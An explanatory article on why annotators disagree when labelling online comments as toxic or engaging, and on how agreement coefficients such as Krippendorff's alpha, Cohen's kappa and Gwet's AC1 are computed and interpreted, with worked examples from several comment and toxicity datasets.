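# Annotator disagreement over toxic and engaging comments: what agreement coefficients measure and how ambiguous labels limit classifier scores

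## Toxic and engaging comments, and how people label them

Annotators read online comments and give them labels such as "toxic" or "engaging". They may be trained students or crowd workers who earn a few cents per comment. Researchers use the labels to study public discussion and to build classifiers, programs that label new comments automatically. Annotators often disagree. Researchers report how far they agree as an agreement coefficient, a number that compares observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance.

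Suppose a reader posts this invented comment under a news story about bus cuts:

> The mayor is a clown. Scrapping the night buses saves two million a year, and the hospital alone will spend more than that on taxis for its nurses.

Two careful annotators can both understand a comment and still label it differently. One finds an insult and a reasoned argument, and labels the comment both toxic and engaging. The other thinks an engaging comment must show some respect for the person it discusses, and labels this one only toxic because it uses the word "clown". They disagree about what "engaging" covers. The codebook, the written rules that tell annotators when a label applies, should settle that.

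Codebooks differ on this point. *Overview of the GermEval 2021 Shared Task* (Risch, Stoll and colleagues, 2021) describes a German dataset of toxic, engaging and fact-claiming Facebook comments. One qualifying feature is enough for a label in that dataset, so the bus comment would get both labels. In *Constructive Language in News Comments*, Kolhatkar and Taboada (2017) based their definition of "constructive" on a survey of internet users, who wanted comments that try to create a civil dialogue. The second annotator could cite this definition. The toxic label is easier to decide here. The codebook in *When Platforms Pay Users to Correct Misinformation* (2026), a study of the Chinese platform Weibo, counts an insult or contempt from the commenter as toxic and civil criticism as non-toxic.

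Real comments that are both toxic and engaging are easy to find. *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026) reproduces one that moderators removed. Its writer calls politicians stupid, then argues that opportunities should depend only on merit. Perspective API, a Google service that scores text, gave the comment a toxicity score of 0.83 out of 1.

Moderators use both labels. Toxic comments are sent for review, because hate speech lowers readers' opinion of a discussion and drives some of them away. Engaging comments can be highlighted, as the New York Times has long done by hand with its "NYT Picks". Kolhatkar, Thain and colleagues (2020), in *Classifying Constructive Comments*, argue for automating the highlighting too, and cite an experiment in which people who had seen thoughtful comments then wrote better ones themselves. The bus comment has no obvious place on a single scale from bad to good, which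 is why multi-label annotation lets a comment carry several labels, or none.

### From codebook to test score

In *Joint Detection of Constructive Speech, Hate Speech and Agreement in Online Conversations*, Dencker, Karg and Enevoldsen (2026) had annotators label English and Danish comments, most of them from Twitter, as hateful or not and, separately, as constructive or not.

Annotators start with the codebook, which defines hateful elements as expressions of a motivation to degrade, harass or intimidate people over political differences or out of prejudice. Under its rules of thumb, insults typically count, but accusing someone else of being hateful does not unless the writer adds something degrading. Because insults only "typically" count, annotators must still decide whether an insult such as "clown" is hateful in a given comment.

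During training, five Danish political science students worked through the first 200 English tweets with the researchers, argued over their disagreements and revised the codebook as they went. A finished codebook therefore partly reflects early disputes, and people who didn't help write it may apply it differently from those who did.

After training, annotators judge comments independently, because agreement reached through discussion would not show whether they would have agreed on their own. At least three annotators judged each of the 5,839 English Twitter comments. Many projects cannot afford that, so several people label only a small part of the data, the overlap sample, and one person labels each remaining comment. Researchers then compute the coefficient on the overlap sample and assume that it holds for the rest. For example, the reliability test for the GermEval 2021 training data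 covered 105 of the 3,244 comments.

Dencker and colleagues report Krippendorff's alpha, a coefficient that equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. In English, alpha was 0.46 for "hateful" and 0.45 for "constructive". In the larger Danish batch, it was 0.58 for "hateful" and 0.36 for "constructive". Annotators had the same codebook in both languages, but agreement on "constructive" was much lower than on "hateful" in Danish and only slightly lower in English.

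A classifier normally needs one answer per comment, so researchers combine the annotators' judgements into a gold label, the single label they treat as correct. For the English tweets, Dencker and colleagues took the majority vote and dropped every comment on which the annotators split three ways (the choices included "unclassifiable"). This removed about one in nine comments, which were among those people had found hardest, and left 5,199. For the larger Danish batch, the team discussed disagreements, and the leader of the data collection settled any that remained. Under both methods, a comment can get the same gold label whether the annotators were unanimous or split two to one.

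The researchers then train a classifier on most of the comments and compare its output with the gold labels of the others. The usual scores start from two ratios. Precision is the share of the comments the classifier marks toxic that are toxic by gold label. Recall is the share of the gold-toxic comments that it finds. Take 100 invented test comments:

| | Classifier marks toxic | Classifier marks not toxic |
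|---|---|---|
| Gold label toxic | 15 | 5 |
| Gold label not toxic | 10 | 70 |

Precision for "toxic" is 15/25, or 0.60, and recall is 15/20, or 0.75. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, 2PR/(P + R), which gives 0.67. The same calculation for "not toxic" gives 0.90. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the two F1 scores, 0.785, and gives each class equal weight. The GermEval organisers instead averaged precision over the classes, did the same for recall, and took the harmonic mean of those two averages, which gives 0.789 here. This small difference can matter when comparing two papers' scores to the second decimal.

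Equal weight matters because toxic comments are usually the minority. A program that called all 100 comments "not toxic" would label 80 correctly but have a macro-F1 of only 0.44. The best model of Dencker and colleagues scores 0.86 on the hateful dimension when each class is weighted by its size. It scores 0.67 for hateful comments, 0.91 for the large class of non-hateful comments and 0.62 for unclassifiable ones, an unweighted average of 0.73.

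These calculations treat the gold label as correct. If two of three annotators called the bus comment engaging, a prediction that matches the third annotator's label counts as an error.

### Agreement, reliability and validity

Agreement is how often the annotators gave the same label to the same comment. Reliability is whether other annotators with the same codebook would produce the same labels. Validity is whether the labels capture what the researchers meant, which even complete agreement between annotators does not guarantee.

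Napoles, Tetreault and colleagues (2017) checked reliability unusually directly in *Finding Good Conversations Online*. Their Yahoo News Annotated Comments Corpus holds 2,400 comment threads, with 9,160 comments labelled individually. They were looking for conversations that are engaging, respectful or informative, and they applied the "constructive" label to whole threads. Some annotators were professional editors, who had two training sessions and 2,000 words of guidelines. Others were untrained crowd workers. Three people from one group or the other judged each thread, and both groups judged a shared set of 300.

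Alpha for "constructive" was similar within each group, at 0.48 for the editors and 0.52 for the crowd workers, and both groups called roughly half of the Yahoo threads constructive. But on the 300 shared threads, the two groups' majority labels matched only 61% of the time, and about half would match by chance. Some of the disagreement may come from the 8% of threads where at least one group had no majority. Napoles and colleagues conclude that crowdsourcing is reliable for labelling threads. That is fair for "personal stories", where the groups matched on 94% of threads, but it seems too generous for "constructive".

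The validity of Perspective API's toxicity labels is doubtful. Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary that runs the API, publicly defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and also likely to make people leave a discussion. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) points out that the annotators' instructions required only one of these conditions. A rude comment that is unlikely to make people leave is therefore toxic under the instructions but not under the published definition. Even perfect agreement among the annotators would not reveal this mismatch, because they all followed the same instructions.

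### Two meanings of "engaging"

The word "engaging" invites the same trouble, because researchers have used it for two different properties.

Risch and Krestel (2020), in *Top Comment or Flop Comment?*, defined an engaging comment as one that draws upvotes and replies. They used these reactions, rather than annotators, to identify engaging comments among 61 million from the Guardian's website. Because early comments receive more upvotes and replies, they also corrected for position. They calculated the share of upvotes or replies that each of the first ten comments under an article received, and compared it with the average for comments in the same position under other articles. They labelled comments above the average "top" and those below it "flop".

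Upvotes and replies do not always go together. A jibe that Brexit supporters were making Britain second-rate drew 2,615 upvotes but only 3 replies, while a question about why some people so opposed gay marriage drew 82 upvotes and 20 replies. Upvotes also reflect readers' politics. One survey found that 73% of the site's readers had voted Labour in 2017, and the comments with the most engagement mentioned Labour more often than those with the least. Risch and Krestel acknowledge that upvotes cannot readily separate good comments from bad ones. In the Yahoo data, Napoles and colleagues likewise found almost no relation between thumbs up or down and whether a thread was constructive.

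Toxicity can make a comment more engaging in this sense. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study in which toxic conversations on Twitter had larger and deeper reply trees than others, and an experiment in which removing toxic posts reduced the time people spent on their feeds. A moderator who promoted comments because they drew replies could therefore end up promoting abuse.

For GermEval 2021, Risch and a different group of organisers switched to the other meaning, deliberative quality. This standard comes from political theory and has three parts. Rationality covers reasons, proposed solutions and relevant personal experience. Reciprocity means taking other users' standpoints seriously, and mutual respect covers politeness and credit to others. A comment can meet this standard and get no replies. The bus comment does well on rationality and badly on respect, which is where the two annotators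 disagreed. Its result on the behavioural measure can't be known until readers react.

### Constructive and toxic at once

The English-language label closest to "deliberative" is "constructive", and Varada Kolhatkar and Maite Taboada have studied it longest. In their 2017 paper, they collected 1,121 comments on ten articles in the Canadian newspaper The Globe and Mail and had three crowd workers judge whether each comment was constructive and rate its toxicity on a four-step scale. The workers called 17.89% of the constructive comments and 21.42% of the non-constructive ones toxic to some degree. Kolhatkar and Taboada concluded that the two categories are "orthogonal", meaning that you can infer little about one from the other.

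One of their examples is similar to the invented comment. The commenter argues that if it is wrong to vote against someone because of gender, it is also wrong to vote for someone because of it, and wonders how many votes Hillary Clinton got that way. All three annotators called the comment toxic, and two of them also called it constructive.

The claim of independence needs qualifying, because nearly all of the overlap lies in the "mildly toxic" step, which included comments that only some people might consider toxic. The two stronger steps contain 1.8% of constructive comments (about 11) and 6.0% of the others (about 31), a gap that is hard to attribute to chance. Constructive comments were therefore just as likely as others to be arguably toxic, but much less likely to be plainly toxic. A codebook still has to allow for comments that are both constructive and strongly toxic, since some do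 exist.

The workers' 87.88% agreement on constructiveness in the same study also calls for some caution. It is a raw percentage, not corrected for chance. The platform also let workers continue only while their answers to a set of test questions matched the authors' own, and people selected this way tend to agree with one another.

Larger datasets followed. *The SFU Opinion and Comments Corpus* (Kolhatkar, Wu and colleagues, 2019) released 663,173 comments from the same newspaper, 1,043 of them annotated for both properties. For the 2020 corpus, which has 12,000 annotated comments, Kolhatkar and colleagues also recorded whether each crowd worker agreed with the opinion in the comment, to check whether people call a comment constructive because they share its view. *SMTCE* (2022) describes a Vietnamese dataset of 10,000 comments with both labels, but used only the constructiveness labels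 because so few of the comments were toxic.

### What scoring services offer in 2026

Companies have mostly sold or given away scores for negative qualities. The main attributes in Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* are toxicity, severe toxicity, insult, profanity, identity attack, threat and sexually explicit language. Jigsaw has also worked on positive qualities. *Re-Ranking News Comments by Constructiveness and Curiosity Significantly Increases Perceived Respect* (2024) reports one of its experiments, and Ben's Bites' *Google's Jigsaw expands Perspective API* relays a TIME report of seven attributes that included nuance. Jigsaw's developers also published a test set for "bridging" attributes, qualities that tend to go with constructive conversation. The set, Conversation AI's *Bridging Comments Benchmark Dataset*, has 11,973 comments labeled for reasoning, curiosity,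 respect and compassion, among others. The developers archived it in August 2025.

Jigsaw will run Perspective API only until December 31, 2026, and will not help users migrate, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. The alternatives that Hartmann and colleagues review (Detoxify, OpenAI's moderation endpoint, Llama Guard and ShieldGemma) are all built to detect harmful content. The advice on the support forum of Discourse, which makes forum software, is for Perspective users to switch to general-purpose language models. These models can score comments for constructiveness if the prompt defines it, and whoever writes that definition faces the same choices as the author of a codebook. A site could also run the classifiers for hateful and constructive comments that Dencker and colleagues have released.

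## How Krippendorff's alpha is computed

Dencker and colleagues' alpha of 0.46 for "hateful" English tweets means that their annotators disagreed 54% as much as chance would produce. Alpha is one minus that ratio:

α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ

Observed disagreement, Dₒ, is the average distance between two judgements of the same comment. For a yes/no label, the distance is 0 if the judgements match and 1 if they differ, so Dₒ is the share of pairs that differ. Expected disagreement, Dₑ, is the average distance between two judgements drawn at random from all the judgements, regardless of comment.

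An alpha of 0 means that two judgements of the same comment are no closer than two picked at random, so the labels carry no information about the comments. Alpha can also fall below 0, either by chance in a small sample or because annotators disagree systematically, for instance if one of them has swapped the codes for "yes" and "no".

### Ten comments and two annotators

*Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) splits the calculation into four steps. Researchers tabulate the judgements in a data matrix, count pairs of labels in a coincidence matrix, choose a difference function that sets the distance between any two labels, and calculate alpha from the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. The paper's smallest example has two annotators, Meg and Owen, and ten items, where 1 can stand for "toxic" and 0 for "not toxic".

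| Meg's label | Owen's label | Comments |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 0 | 4, 5, 7, 8, 10 |
| 0 | 1 | 1, 3, 6 |
| 1 | 0 | 9 |

Meg and Owen agree on six comments and disagree on four. The coincidence matrix counts each comment's pair of judgements twice, once in each order. Comment 1 adds one 0–1 pair and one 1–0 pair, and comment 2 adds two 1–1 pairs.

| | 0 | 1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 | 14 |
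| 1 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Total | 14 | 6 | 20 |

The 20 judgements consist of 14 zeros and 6 ones. These totals leave out which annotator gave each judgement because alpha depends only on the pooled judgements.

The two mismatching cells hold 8 of the 20 pairs, so Dₒ is 0.400. Dₑ is the probability that two judgements drawn at random from the 20, without replacement, differ. The probability of drawing a 0 and then a 1 is 14/20 × 6/19, and a 1 and then a 0 is equally likely, so Dₑ is 168/380, or 0.442. Alpha is 1 − 0.400/0.442, which is 0.095.

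Meg and Owen agree 60% of the time, but two judgements drawn at random from this pool would match 55.8% of the time, mostly because both would be 0. Their agreement is 4.2 percentage points higher than that, out of a possible 44.2, which again gives 0.095. Five of their six agreements are on "not toxic". They agreed on only one of the five comments that at least one of them called toxic.

Ten comments are also very few. If Owen had called comment 1 "not toxic", alpha would have been 0.24.

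### Missing judgements

In most projects, some annotators skip some comments. Krippendorff shows how to handle the missing labels in an example with four annotators, twelve items and five categories, numbered 1 to 5.

| Items | Categories the annotators chose |
|---|---|
| 1 | three 1s |
| 2 | three 2s and one 3 |
| 3 and 4 | four 3s each |
| 5 and 9 | four 2s each |
| 6 | a 1, a 2, a 3 and a 4 |
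| 7 | four 4s |
| 8 | three 1s and one 2 |
| 10 | three 5s |
| 11 | two 1s |
| 12 | one 3 |

Four annotators could have made 48 judgements of these items, but seven are missing, which leaves 41. Only one annotator judged item 12, so that judgement has no other to be compared with. Both Dₒ and Dₑ exclude it and use only the other 40, which are called "pairable".

An item with four judgements yields twelve ordered pairs, while an item with two yields two. To keep items with more judgements from dominating, each pair gets a weight of 1/(m − 1), where m is the number of judgements of that item. Every judgement then counts exactly once. Item 2, which three annotators put in category 2 and one in category 3, has six 2–2 pairs, three 2–3 pairs and three 3–2 pairs. With a weight of one third each, these pairs add 2, 1 and 1 to their cells. Item 6, on which all four annotators differ, adds one third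 to each of twelve cells.

The mismatching cells add up to 8 out of 40, so Dₒ is 0.200. The annotators used the five categories 9, 13, 10, 5 and 3 times, and two judgements drawn at random from that pool would differ 77.9% of the time. Alpha is 1 − 0.200/0.779, or 0.743.

For yes/no labels, Dₒ has a simpler formula, which *RedactionBench* (2026), a benchmark for redacting documents, gives for items with different numbers of annotators. If t of a comment's m annotators call it toxic, the comment adds 2t(m − t)/(m − 1) to a sum, which is then divided by the number of pairable judgements to give Dₒ. A two-to-one split adds 2, and a unanimous comment adds 0.

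Krippendorff's alpha can be computed when some ratings are missing, but it cannot correct for why they are missing. If annotators skip the comments they find hardest, alpha will overstate their agreement.

### Yes/no labels and severity scales

So far, any two different labels have been equally far apart. That is the nominal difference function, and it suits categories with no order. If the numbers 1 to 5 were degrees of severity, a 2 against a 3 would be a much milder disagreement than a 1 against a 5. The general formulas leave room for this:

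Dₒ = (1/n) × Σ o(c,k) × δ²(c,k)

Dₑ = (1/(n(n − 1))) × Σ n(c) × n(k) × δ²(c,k)

Here o(c,k) is the entry in the coincidence matrix for labels c and k, n(c) is the number of times annotators used label c, n is the number of pairable judgements, and δ² is the difference function. Both sums run over all ordered pairs of labels.

The interval function squares the numerical gap between two labels, so the distance is 1 between labels 1 and 2, and 9 between labels 1 and 4. The ordinal function uses only the order of the labels and how often annotators used them. It adds half the judgements at each of the two labels to all the judgements at labels between them, then squares the sum. In the four-annotator data, the distance between labels 1 and 2 is ((9 + 13)/2)² = 11² = 121. The distance between the rarer labels 4 and 5 is 4² = 16.

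For the same 40 judgements, alpha is 0.743 when they are treated as nominal data, 0.815 as ordinal data and 0.849 as interval data. It rises because three quarters of the mismatched pairs are only one step apart, compared with about half expected by chance. Under the interval function, the average squared distance is 0.43 within an item and 2.87 in the pool.

Annotators can disagree about a yes/no label in only one way, so the distance assigned to that disagreement cancels out of the ratio and all three functions give the same alpha. The choice of function matters when annotators grade toxicity, as Kolhatkar and Taboada's crowd workers did on a four-level scale.

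*Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007) gives an example with a scale of the same length. Five observers read 40 newspaper articles about an election and rated how each one portrayed the challenger, from 0 for a sure loser to 3 for a likely winner. Alpha was 0.760 when the ratings were treated as ordinal data and 0.477 when they were treated as nominal data.

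Their coincidence matrix also shows what happens when researchers cut a scale into yes and no. Merging its cells gives these values:

| What counts as "yes" | Alpha |
|---|---|
| 1, 2 or 3 | 0.69 |
| 2 or 3 | 0.63 |
| 3 only | 0.43 |

The same judgements therefore give alphas from 0.43 to 0.76, although the lowest value is partly due to the rarity of the top rating. Annotators of toxic comments could likewise rank them in much the same order and still disagree about which ones count as toxic, so a low alpha for a yes/no label doesn't rule out agreement on the ranking. A high ordinal alpha also doesn't guarantee agreement on yes/no labels later derived from the scale. If a classifier will learn from the yes/no labels, the alpha for those labels is the one that matters.

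Researchers should choose the difference function based on what the labels mean, before they see which one gives the highest alpha. The interval function assumes equal steps, which is hard to defend for toxicity because the step from "not toxic" to "mildly toxic" may be much larger or smaller than the next one. The ordinal function avoids that assumption, but Gwet objects in *On Krippendorff's Alpha Coefficient* that its distances depend on the sample and have no straightforward interpretation. Two datasets with the same codebook can have different distances between the same two labels.

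### What counts as chance agreement

Alpha and several alternative coefficients all fit the formula (Aₒ − Aₑ)/(1 − Aₑ), where Aₒ is observed agreement and Aₑ is the agreement expected by chance. For complete yes/no data, the coefficients have the same Aₒ (0.60 for Meg and Owen) and differ only in how they define chance agreement.

| Coefficient | Model of chance | Expected agreement | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
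| Scott's pi | Both annotators draw labels from one shared pool | 0.580 | 0.048 |
| Fleiss' kappa | As for pi, with any number of annotators | 0.580 | 0.048 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | A shared pool, without drawing the same judgement twice | 0.558 | 0.095 |
| Cohen's kappa | Each annotator draws from a personal pool | 0.560 | 0.091 |
| Gwet's AC1 | Annotators guess only occasionally, and chance agreement is highest when all labels are equally common | 0.420 | 0.310 |

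Scott calculated chance agreement from the pooled judgements, 70% zeros and 30% ones, and got 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. Krippendorff's alpha uses the same pool but never pairs a judgement with itself, which changes the result noticeably with 20 judgements and hardly at all with 2,000. Cohen used each annotator's own label rates. Meg said "toxic" 20% of the time and Owen 40%, so chance agreement is 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.56.

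Despite its name, Fleiss' kappa extends Scott's pi to several annotators, as Artstein and Poesio explain in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*. Many later papers adopted the name, so a "kappa" for three or more annotators is often a version of pi and very close to alpha.

AC1 differs most from the other coefficients. Gwet argues that at most a small part of the judgements arose by chance, so researchers shouldn't treat them all as if they did. In his model, lopsided use of the labels is a sign that annotators were not guessing, so it lowers expected agreement. For a yes/no label, his expected agreement is 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of "yes" judgements. Scott's model gives the same formula for expected disagreement.

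That assumption gives misleading results when annotators really do guess. Two people who each labeled 5% of comments toxic at random, without reading them, would agree on about 90.5% of the comments. Their alpha would be about 0 and their AC1 about 0.90. A coefficient meant to show whether labels depend on the comments should not give such a pair a high score, although Gwet could fairly reply that hardly anyone annotates like that.

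*Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) cites simulations by Konstantinidis and colleagues in which AC1 often varied less from sample to sample than several versions of kappa. They recommend AC1 for small samples with very uneven labels. The paper also cites Vach and Gerke's warning that replacing kappa with AC1 changes the underlying model and does not correct the kappa estimate. According to *Counting on Consensus* (2026), some language researchers with extremely uneven labels now report AC1 beside kappa. This is reasonable as long as nobody treats the higher AC1 value as a correction of kappa.

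The choice of coefficient often matters little. On the four-annotator data, Gwet obtained 0.743 for alpha, 0.761 for Fleiss' kappa, 0.763 for a version of Cohen's kappa for several annotators, and 0.775 for AC1. The annotators mostly agreed, and no category dominated.

### The argument over Cohen's kappa

Hayes and Krippendorff object that Cohen's kappa is unsuitable for judging reliability because it accepts each annotator's personal habits as part of the baseline. Annotators who use the labels equally often get a lower kappa than annotators who don't, for the same amount of agreement. Two invented pairs of annotators, each with 100 comments, show the effect:

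| | Similar standards | One strict, one lenient |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "toxic" | 15 | 15 |
| Only annotator A says "toxic" | 15 | 30 |
| Only annotator B says "toxic" | 15 | 0 |
| Neither says "toxic" | 55 | 55 |
| Raw agreement | 70% | 70% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.286 | 0.355 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.289 | 0.289 |

In the right-hand column, annotator A calls 45 comments toxic and annotator B only 15. In all 30 disagreements, A chose the toxic label and B did not, which suggests that the two read the codebook differently. Kappa is nevertheless higher there, because Cohen's formula calculates chance agreement from each annotator's own label rates, and the gap between 45 and 15 lowers the agreement expected by chance.

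Artstein and Poesio think this objection goes too far. The table holds raw agreement fixed, but annotators with similar standards would normally agree more often, and that would raise their kappa.

They also give a reason in its favor, using the example of a person who consults two stock analysts. One is an optimist who tends to say "buy", and the other is a pessimist who tends to say "sell". The analysts will agree less often than two like-minded ones would, but when they do agree, their advice deserves more trust. By the same reasoning, the evidence that a comment is toxic is stronger when a strict and a lenient annotator both call it toxic than when two strict annotators do.

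That is a good argument about validity, because it concerns the comments on which people agree. An overlap sample, however, has to represent the comments that only one person labels. If annotator A labels half of those comments and annotator B the other half, A's half will contain about three times as many "toxic" labels as B's, regardless of the comments' content. A reliability coefficient should count that difference as disagreement, as alpha and pi do. Artstein and Poesio also recommend them for this purpose.

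With many annotators, the choice between alpha and a variant based on each annotator's labeling habits hardly affects the result. Artstein and Poesio compared the two in a study with 18 annotators, and the values never differed beyond the third decimal place.

### Intervals, and the test against zero

Alpha is computed from a sample of comments, and another sample would give a different value. Hayes and Krippendorff estimate the likely range by bootstrapping, which means drawing many new samples from the existing data. In their example, five observers judged 40 articles, but some observers skipped some articles, so the data contain 159 judgements, which form 239 pairs. Each round of the bootstrap draws 239 pairs at random from these, allowing repeats, and computes alpha. Over 10,000 rounds, the middle 95% of the values ran from 0.708 to 0.808, compared with an ordinal alpha of 0.760 for the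 original data.

The same 10,000 values can be used to estimate the probability that the true alpha is below a required minimum. The estimate was 95% for a minimum of 0.80, a common standard, and just over 1% for 0.70.

Researchers sometimes report instead that alpha is significantly greater than zero. Hayes and Krippendorff call that test "irrelevant" to reliability, and Artstein and Poesio quote Cohen, who in 1960 called such a finding "trivial". A significant alpha shows only that the labels depend on the comments to some extent. If two annotators each call half of 1,000 comments toxic and agree on 550, their alpha is 0.10. Chance alone would produce a value that far from zero less than once in 500 tries, even though the annotators disagree on 450 comments.

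In *Toward improved inference for Krippendorff's Alpha agreement coefficient*, Hughes (2022) found in simulations that the customary bootstrap produces confidence intervals that are much too narrow when samples are small and agreement is high. One cause is that it recalculates observed disagreement in every round but keeps expected disagreement fixed, although both would vary in new data. Hughes proposes a jackknife, which leaves out one item at a time and measures how much the estimate changes.

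On Krippendorff's four-annotator data, the customary interval runs from 0.459 to 1.000, and Hughes's runs from 0.228 to 0.951. Removing item 6, on which all four annotators differed, raises the usual alpha from 0.743 to 0.857. On 365 days of air-quality monitor readings, the two methods gave nearly the same interval. The GermEval reliability test, with 105 comments, falls between these cases in size, so a customary interval for it would probably be somewhat too narrow.

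Resampling comments also keeps the annotators fixed, so the resulting interval leaves out the uncertainty that comes from the choice of annotators. Gwet calculated intervals with and without this uncertainty for the newspaper ratings, treated as nominal data. The interval for alpha ran from 0.34 to 0.61 for the five original observers, and from 0.24 to 0.72 when he allowed for a different set of observers. A project that plans to hire new annotators for the rest of its comments needs the wider interval.

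## When a low coefficient means a rare category and when it means a hard one

A narrow interval around a low alpha shows that agreement really is low, but it doesn't show why. Annotators may find the category hard to judge, or the category may be so rare that a few mistakes outnumber the comments they agree belong to it.

### The same annotators, fewer toxic comments

Suppose two annotators each judge 90% of toxic comments correctly and 90% of non-toxic ones, and make their mistakes independently. Both are right about 81% of the comments and both are wrong about 1%. They therefore agree on 82%, however many of the comments are toxic. Alpha changes all the same, because expected disagreement depends on how often the annotators use each label. These are the results for 1,000 comments:

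| Truly toxic | Both say "toxic" | They disagree | Both say "not toxic" | Alpha | Share of "toxic" labels that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 410 | 180 | 410 | 0.64 | 90% |
| 20% | 170 | 180 | 650 | 0.53 | 69% |
| 5% | 50 | 180 | 770 | 0.25 | 32% |
| 1% | 18 | 180 | 802 | 0.07 | 8% |

When half the comments are toxic, half the judgements are "toxic" too, so two judgements drawn at random differ half the time. This expected disagreement is 0.50 and the observed disagreement is 0.18, so alpha is 1 − 0.18/0.50, or 0.64. When 5% of 1,000 comments are toxic, each annotator correctly flags 45 of the 50 toxic comments and wrongly flags 95 of the other 950. The prevalence of the label, its share of all judgements, is then 14%. Expected disagreement drops to 2 × 0.14 × 0.86, or 0.241, while observed disagreement stays at 0.18, so alpha drops to 0.25.

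The annotators are equally careful in every row, so the lower alphas don't reflect sloppier work. But the "toxic" labels do become less accurate. In the 5% row, about two in three are mistakes, and a classifier trained on one annotator's labels would learn from those mistakes.

Rarity alone doesn't make alpha low. If the same annotators wrongly flagged only 1% of non-toxic comments, alpha in the 5% row would be 0.73. If they found every toxic comment but still wrongly flagged 10% of the others, it would be only 0.31. Nearly all the comments are non-toxic, so false alarms produce most of the disagreement. The codebook's rules for when a label does *not* apply therefore matter most for a rare category.

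### Agreement on 96% of images, and an alpha of 0.56

*AnimalFarm* (Chu, Leng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether image generators would make hateful pictures in which cats, pigs and other characters stand in for ethnic or religious groups. Two annotators independently labeled each of 13,124 generated images hateful or not. They agreed on 96.0% of the images, but alpha was 0.562.

Those two figures are enough to calculate the prevalence of the rarer label. The annotators disagreed on 521 images, so observed disagreement is 0.0397. With an alpha of 0.562, expected disagreement is 0.0397/(1 − 0.562), or 0.091. For a yes/no label, expected disagreement equals 2p(1 − p), where p is the prevalence of the rarer label, so p is 4.8%.

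The rare label here is "not hateful", because the researchers had asked the generators for hateful scenes. Their published counts imply that both annotators called 12,239 images hateful and 364 non-hateful. *Positive agreement* and *negative agreement* measure, for each label separately, the share of judgements with that label that the other annotator matched. This share is 2a/(2a + d), where a is the number of images to which both annotators gave the label and d is the number to which only one did. It is 0.98 for "hateful" and 0.58 for "not hateful".

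Whether 0.58 is a problem depends on what the labels are for. Chu and colleagues mainly wanted to know how many of the images were hateful, and reported 95.9%. That share would be between 93.3% and 97.2% however the disputed images were labeled. The harmless images would be a much less reliable set of examples for training a classifier.

The counts also allow a separate calculation for each way of making the images:

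| How the generator made the image | Images | Disagreements | Both "not hateful" | Raw agreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From a text description | 7,956 | 141 | 5 | 98.2% | 0.06 |
| By editing an existing image | 2,903 | 231 | 235 | 92.0% | 0.63 |
| Over two rounds of conversation | 2,265 | 149 | 124 | 93.4% | 0.59 |

The images made from text descriptions have the highest raw agreement and by far the lowest alpha. Rarity probably explains part of this, since fewer than 1% of the judgements were "not hateful". But when a third annotator settled the disputed images, the verdicts split almost evenly, 74 hateful to 67 not, which suggests that the images were ambiguous rather than that one annotator had slipped. For the images from the two-round conversations, the third annotator called 122 of the 149 disputed ones hateful, which looks more like slips in one direction. Chu and colleagues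 trace most disagreements to unclear visual cues, such as colours or an animal's clothing, and few to explicit props such as a noose.

The annotators also saw the original prompt or source image before judging, so they knew which stereotype to look for. This may have raised agreement on "hateful" above what people who saw only the image being judged would reach.

### One mark among 632 judgements

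A coefficient for a rare category can also be based on almost no data. In *The Punjabi Geet Toxicity Dataset (PGT-FG)*, Kaur, Kaur and colleagues (2026) had four native speakers label 30-second segments of Punjabi songs for toxicity and for eight kinds of toxic content. On the 158 segments that all four labeled, Fleiss' kappa was 0.65 for toxicity overall and −0.0016 for casteism (insults or discrimination based on caste).

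Kaur and colleagues attribute the casteism result to "very few positive examples". The reported value is consistent with just one. If one annotator marks one 30-second segment as casteist and the other 631 judgements are all negative, kappa is −0.0016 (Krippendorff's alpha would be exactly 0). If two annotators had marked that same segment, kappa would have been 0.33, rising to 0.67 with three and 1 with all four.

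They add that annotators may need context to tell a casteist line from a reference to caste as social identity, which would make the category hard to label as well as rare. This is plausible, but one mark is not enough to confirm it or rule it out.

None of the four annotators used the label for religious insults on the shared segments, so they agreed completely. The coefficient is undefined because observed and expected disagreement are both zero. Kaur and colleagues rightly warn against reading an undefined coefficient as disagreement. The complete agreement is not evidence of reliability either, since four people who never looked for religious insults would have produced the same data.

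Other categories show that rarity and low agreement don't always go together. In the full dataset of 2,396 segments, drug references occur in 5.6% and gang references in 9.5%, yet kappa was 0.75 for drugs and only 0.50 for gangs. Rarity can't explain the lower kappa for gang references, which are more common, unless the shared segments had a very different mix. Annotators probably find it harder to decide what counts as a gang reference. Sentiment had a kappa of only 0.25, although none of its three values is rare. Negative, neutral and positive each cover at least 16% of the segments.

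### Is it a paradox?

In 1990 Feinstein and Cicchetti published two papers titled "High agreement but low kappa", which described two paradoxes. The first, in Gwet's summary, is that when expected agreement is high, the correction for chance turns high raw agreement into a low kappa. The second is that unequal label rates can raise kappa, as they did for the strict and lenient annotators in the earlier example. Gwet says both paradoxes also affect alpha, but only the first clearly does, since alpha was the same for both pairs in that example.

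Many researchers share this complaint. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* calls a low kappa for a rare disease "a highly contradictory result". *Liberal-Conservative Hierachies of Reliability Estimators* (2024) describes growing criticism of kappa and alpha since 2013.

Gwet's remedy is AC1, which assumes that an annotator is certain about some comments and flips a fair coin for the rest. Chance agreement can arise only where at least one annotator flips a coin, and the labels will match in half of those cases. Nobody can observe how often annotators flip coins, so Gwet estimates it as 4p(1 − p). AC1's expected agreement is half of that, the 2p(1 − p) given earlier. It can't exceed 0.5, as *High Agreement and High Prevalence* points out, whereas alpha's expected agreement approaches 1 for very rare labels.

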